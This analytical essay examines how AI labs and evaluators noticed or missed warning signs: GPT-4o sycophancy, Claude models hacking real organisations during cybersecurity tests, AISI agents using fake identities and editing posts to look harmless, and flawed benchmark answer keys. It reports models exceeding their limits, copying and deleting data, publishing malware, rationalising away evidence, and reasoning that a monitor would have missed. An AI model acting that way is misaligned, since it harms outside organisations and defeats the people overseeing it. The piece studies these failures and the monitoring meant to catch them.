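Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 20% of updates are badly sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Once testers report unease, the chance that an update is sycophantic is 43%. Then the update does well in an A/B test, as 60% of non-sycophantic updates do. What this adds depends on how users react to flattery:

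| Assumption about users | Sycophantic updates that do well in A/B tests | Chance of sycophancy after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| They dislike flattery | 30% | 27% |
| They like flattery | 90% | 53% |

If users like flattery, a good result should make the testers' doubts more worrying.

A 2023 Anthropic study had already found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over accurate ones. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article quoted on ziyunli's website, reported that some OpenAI staff had warned that overusing signals of user preference could make models unsafe. Engineers kept relying on these signals because GPT-4o had been so successful with users.

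To weigh the testers' doubts properly, OpenAI also needed to know how often such doubts had been right before, and it has not published a record of this. The programmer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison (2025)). That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI would have had no reason to write about an update that made testers uneasy but turned out fine.

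### Could anyone have checked the doubt?

Another explanation is that nobody knew how to turn "slightly off" into a question they could test. This fits OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. It fits less well with three employees' account to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The article describes the channel before the launch decision. If the events happened in that order, the team had already identified what was bothering it and had begun to treat it as a problem to investigate.

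Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may mean only that sycophancy was not on the list of things for testers to look for, or the concern may have become vaguer before it reached the decision-makers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

OpenAI also could have followed up without a finished benchmark. It could have given HH and the March version the same 200 mediocre business plans, then asked people who didn't know which model was which to count how often each one called a plan brilliant. OpenAI doesn't mention such a check in either of its accounts. After the public complaints, teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They evidently had the skill to investigate, although by then they also had many examples and an urgent reason.

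### A gate to pass, or a decision to make

Staff may also have treated the review as a set of requirements to meet so that the update could launch. Some safety tests could block a launch, but OpenAI had no comparably formal process for problems with a model's personality. The company also expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which may have made a vague concern seem less important. But OpenAI says it did weigh the testers' doubts, and staff would have had little reason to discuss them if they had cared only about passing the required tests.

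OpenAI describes that discussion as a choice between launching the update and withholding it, and doesn't mention the option of waiting a few days to find out what the testers were reacting to. When people ask whether the evidence is strong enough to stop a launch, a good score will usually outweigh an impression. If they had treated the doubts as something to investigate, they might have asked why experienced testers were uneasy about a model that scored so well. OpenAI says that other evidence outweighed the doubts, but doesn't say that anyone explained them away.

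This is the best argument that framing mattered, but it relies on a short account that OpenAI wrote after it knew the outcome. Commercial goals could also explain the choice. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for its product team, and HH did well on it. OpenAI has not published any messages from before the launch that might help distinguish between these explanations.

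### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give vibe checks more weight, add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In July 2025, Georgetown Law wrote that outsiders could not tell whether the company had made the fixes it announced.

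OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) is good evidence that OpenAI has now added the tests. It reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy evaluation and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it scored the evaluation the same way, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer, much as HH had learned to satisfy users.

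An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than its predecessor, though the model still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. When the auditors tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025, the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed from an earlier test in August. A good result at launch may therefore not stay accurate for long.

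OpenAI broadened its tests again that autumn. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, which had been only a research topic in April.

The company has also traced at least one odd habit to its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models kept mentioning goblins, and use of the word rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so they were nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere. A training reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour. But mentions of goblins are much easier to count than flattery, and the models were already in use when the habit spread.

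Evidence that testers' impressions now carry more weight is harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, but these are formal evaluations. OpenAI does investigate bad scores. After GPT-5.5 scored low on hate speech, for example, the company found that the test had penalized translations that OpenAI's policies allow. There appears to be no public example of the company holding back a launch because testers felt uneasy, though a short delay might never become public.

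OpenAI has had strong commercial reasons to keep using user data. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by year-end. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a similar conflict, this time between two sets of measurements. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model for paying ChatGPT users, broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for its predecessor. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and the company launched the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) says the company will keep monitoring and investigate why the results disagreed.

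The decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because OpenAI had designed the simulations to be unusually difficult and disclosed the disagreement at launch. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial with real users could easily include too few to reveal a problem. As with HH, OpenAI released the model before resolving the disagreement.

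## Anthropic's cybersecurity tests: signs of live internet access unnoticed for months

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update before its release. At Anthropic, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking skill in 2026, and nobody seems to have noticed for months. Anthropic and the company that built the tests both believed the models had no internet access. The first known break-in was in January, but Anthropic found none of them until July, when a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to search its transcripts. The transcripts were full of evidence, but there is no sign that anyone had seen it and dismissed it.

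### How the tests went wrong

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". A partner company, Irregular, built the test environments. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. But a misconfiguration had left the machines online. When the models could not get the flag in the intended way, some looked elsewhere.

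| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Copied the real company's user data and deleted records |
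| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that relied on a public software repository | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |

The seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, and a reader could easily have noticed something odd in them. Opus 4.7 described its target as a real website with real users. Mythos 5 wrote early on that one obstacle "smells like the REAL internet", then decided in its next step that the internet was simulated. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abandon the task once it could no longer reach its target, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from quitting. It tried seven more times, and the run continued until it had used up its token budget, the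 amount of text it was allowed to process.

Mythos 5 had therefore noticed an anomaly and explained it away. Its evaluators apparently never saw the anomaly at all.

### How Anthropic found the break-ins

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to the test they were taking. Security teams at both companies detected the activity.

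On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests to see whether Claude had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found possible cases that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins either.

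Anthropic's review, which used AI agents to search the transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

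The scan caught all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A scan with an independent 80% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the scan could have missed other incidents.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Once Anthropic searched for internet access, it found the first three incidents within a day. The evidence was easy to find with the right question and tools, which leaves open why nobody had searched before.

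The most basic reason is that nobody had tested whether the environments were sealed. An evaluator could have tried to open an outside website from a test machine before the model started. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

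The belief that the tests were sealed also made them seem harmless. In its July account, Anthropic noted that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". These exercises often include realistic details, so even a reviewer who opened a transcript, believing the test was sealed, might have mistaken a real company's website for part of the scenario, as some of the models did.

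Evaluators may also have looked mainly at scores. None of the runs that Anthropic describes in detail appears to have captured the flag. Mythos 5 ran out of time, the Opus 4.6 version ran out of tokens, Opus 4.7 lost access to the real company's system, and the internal research model backed away from its target. In a table of results, these runs would have looked like ordinary failures on hard tasks. The focus on scores is an inference from how such tests work, but it fits Anthropic's admission that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly.

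The number of transcripts is a weaker explanation, because it doesn't explain why nobody searched them for internet access until July. At an hour per run, one person would need about 70 years of full-time work to read all 141,006, but AI agents searched them in about two days. Anthropic was already using automated reviews before July, though generally only on a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and a sample of 10% a 52% chance. The odds of catching the misconfiguration itself may have been better, because other runs could have reached the internet without attacking anyone.

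Live monitoring could have stopped the break-ins even if no evaluator was curious about the transcripts. Each run lasted at least about 10 hours, which left plenty of time to step in. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but not these. In August it introduced a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a person when the model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Such monitors also have to be hard to fool, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have led another of its monitors to find nothing wrong.

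Irregular shares some responsibility. It built all four test environments, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Organisations running a test together can easily assume that the other has checked the basics, though Anthropic did not say in its July account that this happened. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported at the time that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

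The untested belief that the machines were isolated explains the most, because it made the other omissions seem reasonable. Few people would set up an alarm for internet traffic on a machine they think is offline. Testing that belief would also have been the easiest fix.

General carelessness fits the evidence less well. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It was also checking the environments it used for training. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

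### What this says about framing

The prompts are unusually good evidence of what the evaluators expected, because Anthropic wrote them before anything went wrong. But they are not evidence of what staff thought the tests were for, since someone in a confirmation, hoops or inquiry frame could equally believe that a test is cut off from the internet.

Apparently nobody noticed an anomaly, so the case also cannot show whether framing predicts who investigates one after noticing it. It shows only that expectations may affect whether anyone looks for anomalies.

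OpenAI's disclosure allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Anthropic already had the transcripts it reviewed in July, and it had used AI to review transcripts before. On July 21 it gained a specific question, whether its own models had done something similar, and it had an answer within three days. This suggests that the question mattered more than skill or data. However, the disclosure also made the subject urgent, and nobody can separate the effect of the question from that of the urgency. Anthropic might have found the incidents just as quickly in May if its managers had made a general review of transcripts a priority.

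Somebody may also have seen an odd transcript and dismissed it. Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration before the review, but a passing doubt that nobody wrote down would be hard to find afterwards.

Anthropic has described a clearer case of people dismissing warnings in a different part of its work. In spring 2026, it was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains its models on, faster than it could vet them. During a freeze of about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

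Those reviewers had a warning and attributed it to a harmless cause. They may have expected another false alarm or been trying to get through a backlog. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the models' behaviour in the break-ins. If so, the two failures are linked, but dismissing a warning is a different mistake from never checking whether a test machine is online.

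### How the diagnosis changed

On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. The models had been told that they were offline, and in their written reasoning they usually described what they found as part of a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake.

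By August 31, Anthropic was saying that the incidents were not only operational failures. On September 9 it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identified two problems with the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

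Anthropic had tested its first explanation by restarting the models from points partway through the transcripts and changing the information they received. One restart point was just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software. With the original evidence, about 11% of reruns included a statement that the target might be real. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, 88% did. But Mythos 5 went ahead with actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns either way. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have made it act more cautiously.

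In reruns where a message explicitly told Mythos 5 that the system was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated system where it could upload the software instead. Separate copies of the model judged most of the evidence to be real when Anthropic showed it to them piece by piece.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during its attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always acknowledged that its actions were not authorized. It had enough information to recognize this earlier but had not considered whether anyone had given it permission.

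The experiments also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic had reported that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped on its own after recognizing a real company. It cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents were not a proper comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, the model backed off within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was probably luck. Anthropic deserves credit for checking a result it liked, which Dunbar's biologists seldom did.

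Anthropic may have been explaining away an anomaly in July, when it published a fairly comforting cause before testing it. That cause was also less embarrassing for a company that sells AI models, which may have made it easier to accept. The explanation was hasty, which Anthropic attributes to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. But it also said in July that its understanding might change, and within six weeks it had run the tests that changed it.

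The September diagnosis also has limits. Anthropic could not recreate the original environments exactly, and it relied heavily on AI graders to classify the models' answers. Attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 doubted what it was writing. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The new diagnosis added to the old one. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models behaved badly after an operational failure gave them the chance, and the July account had underestimated their bad behavior.

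### An alarm at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected its own incident much faster, even though it too lacked monitoring designed for the evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project.

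The actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so its evaluators knew the agents were online. They still did not watch what the agents did there. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

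AISI caught the problem sooner because a security team monitoring general network traffic raised the alarm. Detection didn't depend on what the evaluators expected or on anyone being curious enough to open a transcript. This was partly luck, since an agent that hadn't used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. At least one outsider seems to have noticed the problem before AISI stopped the runs. Someone publicly challenged the agent's proposed code, and the agent was still active and edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

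The evaluation team's quick response is harder to interpret. Its members may have been more inclined to investigate than most evaluators. But the alert came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, which had given anyone running such tests a new reason to take odd traffic seriously. AISI has since begun checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 23, 2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

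### The actions Anthropic disclosed in October

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more incidents that raised similar questions about detection. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around access restrictions, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

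*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one case. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

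The 81 days include both the time before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Only the first part is a failure to notice an anomaly, and the two dates do not show how long that part lasted.

Anthropic says it observed the October cases in its own evaluations and internal use. In August it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents, which may have helped reveal such cases. Its July search would have been poorly suited to finding the false tip, because Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the internet when they should not have, and Haiku 4.5 was meant to be on real webpages. To notice that submitting the form was odd, a reviewer would need to have decided beforehand what the model was allowed to do on a page, as well as whether it could visit one.

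### Waiting for METR

Almost everything known about the break-ins comes from Anthropic. Under an agreement with Anthropic announced on September 9, METR is supposed to provide an independent account. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can talk to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

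METR has published several related reports that are easy to confuse with this one. On August 26 it released an investigation of OpenAI's incident, based on six days at the company. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which suggests that even careful evaluators cannot always trust transcripts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic for METR in October, using only the company's own risk report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

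METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. If Anthropic makes similar redactions to any METR report on the break-ins, readers may get METR's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them.

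METR also checked whether it had missed anything in its own tests, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outside organisations (METR, 2026).

METR could best help answer the question of framing by finding out whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular opened one of the seven transcripts before July 23 and, if so, what they thought it showed.

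## When a model disagrees with the answer key

Nobody seems to have opened the transcripts that contained the evidence in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. When a test has an answer key, a program does check every final answer, but it can record a mismatch only as the model's error. The key is a known result built into the test, like the textbook formula in the pendulum labs. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the score falls and the item looks like any other failure.

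A model can be marked wrong without anyone deciding that it made the error. An evaluator who reads only the total score may never learn that the model disagreed with the answer key, whereas a student who put an odd measurement down to human error had at least noticed it.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key gave √6P/18. These are the same quantity, but the scoring program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the answer no credit. In another problem, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the key was wrong because of an arithmetic slip in the last step. It gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The model correctly answered 2 − √2.

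### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 calculations from current theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing the conditions in one of their recent papers, along with their own unpublished answers. One contributor needed about a day to adapt a calculation from five dimensions to four. To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the researchers asked for and scored numbers that would be hard to guess.

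OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made errors in several problems. The researchers looked more closely and consulted the experts, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

The paper's main text doesn't report what prompted the closer look, how many answers changed from wrong to right, or the original score. If "several" means three to six, Astra would originally have scored between 43 and 46, or 86% to 92%. Someone who stopped there would have had no obvious reason to doubt the result.

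The researchers also adjusted the key in two other places after the final runs, when an automated analysis found two prompts that did not fully specify their conventions. They accepted the conventions the agents had chosen. This was reasonable because the prompts were incomplete, regardless of how the change affected the score. But a future model that chooses a different, equally legitimate convention could still lose the point.

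Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that no agent solved. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt, but they kept the problem because researchers sometimes face similarly imprecise data.

The paper contains no independent evidence of how the researchers saw the test, so we can't be sure that an inquiry frame led them to check. Checking was also easy, because the experts who had written the solutions were co-authors. And when an agent gets nearly everything else right, its few apparent errors look suspicious.

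### How many errors are the key's fault?

A simple calculation justifies that suspicion. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 5% of the keys are wrong, and the model is right on 95% of the items. Assume also that each item has one correct answer, that the model does equally well on items with correct and wrong keys, that its wrong answers never match a wrong key, and that the scoring program makes no mistakes of its own.

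On the 950 items with sound keys, the model makes 47.5 errors on average. On the 50 with faulty keys, it gives 47.5 correct answers, which the program marks wrong, and 2.5 wrong ones. The program therefore records 97.5 errors, and the share that are really correct answers is

47.5 / (47.5 + 47.5 + 2.5) ≈ 49%

The recorded score is about 90%. The same 50 faulty keys matter much less for a weaker model:

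| Model's true accuracy | Recorded errors | Correct answers marked wrong | Share of errors that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 30 | 7% |
| 80% | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| 95% | 97.5 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 99% | 59.5 | 49.5 | 83% |

An evaluator who blames the model for every mismatch with the answer key will usually be right if the model is 60% accurate, but will be wrong about half the time on the same test if the model is 95% accurate.

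The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the model does equally well on items with correct keys and items with faulty ones. People probably make more mistakes in the keys to hard problems, which are also harder for models. If the model were right on only 60% of the items with faulty keys, those keys would still account for 30 of the 97.5 recorded errors, or 31%.

### What the audits found

Ansari and colleagues, mostly at Yale, audited six physics benchmarks because the low published scores did not match physicists' experience of using the models. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Of 250 such questions, 143 had a faulty answer key or problem statement, and on another 95 the model's correct answer had been marked wrong. The model was at fault on only 12, about 5%.

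Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by academic experts, supplied 98 of the 250. Its physics section has 202 questions without images, and the model got up to five attempts at each. The reviewers found 86 of the 98 rejected questions faulty, so at least 43% of the 202 had some defect. Other reviews of the exam found lower rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined closely had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later effort to correct the whole exam, cites a July 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

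The two physics figures differ partly because Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as faults.

The exam's creators kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which probably made the problem worse. In the invented example, filtering 1,000 candidate questions this way with a model that is 80% accurate would keep 240. These would include all 50 questions with faulty keys, raising the share of faulty keys from 5% to 21%. Chandra and colleagues did not filter their problems this way.

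In coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automated tests that the model's program must pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that people had already screened for quality. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or at least 16% of the full benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required particular implementation details and so rejected working programs. OpenAI later audited a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

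| Audit | How the auditors chose items | Items with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics (Ansari and colleagues) | Rejected on every attempt | 86 of 98 (88%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | Not consistently solved by o3 | About 82 of 138 (59%) |
| CMT-Benchmark, condensed matter theory (Ansari and colleagues) | All items | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| CritPt, research-level physics (Ansari and colleagues) | Items for which they had suitable experts | 21 of 56 (38%) |

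Auditors can have expectations too. OpenAI sells the models that were failing these coding tests, and Ansari and colleagues suspected from the start that the benchmarks were at fault. For Humanity's Last Exam and three other benchmarks, their PhD student reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review alongside the question, the answer key and the model's response. Where two students reviewed the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review decided the result. The procedure for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark protected better against suggestion, because reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution.

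Work by Anthropic gives some outside support to the CritPt result. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 32% on the full benchmark, but 87.5% on the 54 problems that Ansari and colleagues kept after repairs. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. The scores are not directly comparable because the two corrected tests used different questions and graders, but both teams found many faults.

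When Ansari and colleagues graded GPT-5.6 Sol against their own experts' solutions, it scored 83% on the 56 audited CritPt problems, even before any repairs. They therefore think most of the gap comes from the grading. But the official solutions are not public, so outsiders can't check which of the model's answers the official grading rejected, or why.

### Wrong answers that score as right

An audit of failed items can only raise a model's score. If the model gives a wrong answer that matches a wrong key, the program counts it as a success and the auditors never see the item. This is a serious gap because impressive scores can also be false.

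Experts who audited CMT-Benchmark found faults in 30 of its 50 questions. If they had checked only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, they would have missed at least 16 of these. Before the audit, the model had at least one accepted answer in four attempts on 36 questions, which left only 14 that it failed every time. Its accepted answers to faulty questions were not necessarily wrong, because it could have guessed an unstated convention correctly. But in one question, about a model of magnetism, the answer key left out a true statement, so an AI model that made the same omission would have passed.

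The audit of Humanity's Last Exam is vulnerable to the same problem. The model stopped as soon as the program accepted an answer, so one lucky guess at a multiple-choice question kept that question from being reviewed. Ansari and colleagues then removed the faulty questions they had found and reported that the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. Most of that rise is probably genuine, but any faulty questions for which the program had accepted the model's answer remained in the test.

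False passes are less likely in TheoPhysEval because two solvers working independently will rarely reach the same unusual number through different mistakes. However, some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so an expert and an agent could occasionally share an error.

Evaluators can also decide in advance which items to check, so that the choice doesn't depend on anyone's curiosity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models on statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key. It found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam. This rule takes little work, but it misses any wrong key that more than one model happens to match. Checking a random sample of the answers marked correct would help catch those.

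### Apple's unsolvable puzzles

In June 2025, the scoring of a puzzle caused a public dispute. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that could be made steadily harder and found that accuracy eventually fell to zero on each, which they took as a sign of fundamental limits. The models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are long superseded, so those claims are now of historical interest.

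In one puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger ones. A program checked each move. According to the solvability rule in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for three can take at most five pairs across. The original experiments included puzzles with more than five pairs and scored every attempt at them as a failure.

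Six pairs can't cross. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first agents to cross arrive in a single boatload, so there can be at most three pairs on the far bank. Somebody has to row back, and one person going alone would split a pair, so a complete pair has to return (or all the agents do, which undoes the progress). After a pair returns, there are at most two pairs on the far bank and at least four on the near one.

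The boat can take one pair over again, but then another pair has to bring it back. The only way out of this cycle is to take all the remaining agents across together, leaving their actors to follow. A boat for three can do this with five pairs, when three agents remain, but not with six, when four remain. A boat for four works for any number of pairs, because two pairs can cross and one can return, so each round trip takes one more pair over.

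Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out the impossible cases within days. Claude Opus wrote most of this comment, but according to its contribution note, Lawsen noticed the mistake. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that the comment was intended as satire, though the fault in the puzzle was real. Lawsen also wrote that models got zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but did not quote any model doing so.

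A model's claim that a problem is impossible needs checking. In TheoPhysEval, Astra without web access called two solvable problems impossible. But when GPT-5.6 Sol replied that a question in another benchmark did not contain enough information, the reviewer agreed, and the answer key was wrong.

Lawsen's other main objection concerned Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). The first version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at around seven disks because Lawsen assumed that models had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers objected, and then argued that models chose to stop early.

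In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle came about 40 moves into a 255-move solution. This is a good answer, since a decision to stop early doesn't explain a wrong move. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its output turned off, and it still collapsed.

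Lawsen also found, in only a few trials, that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the training data probably includes such programs, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. Both results can be correct, because knowing a method and carrying it out are different abilities.

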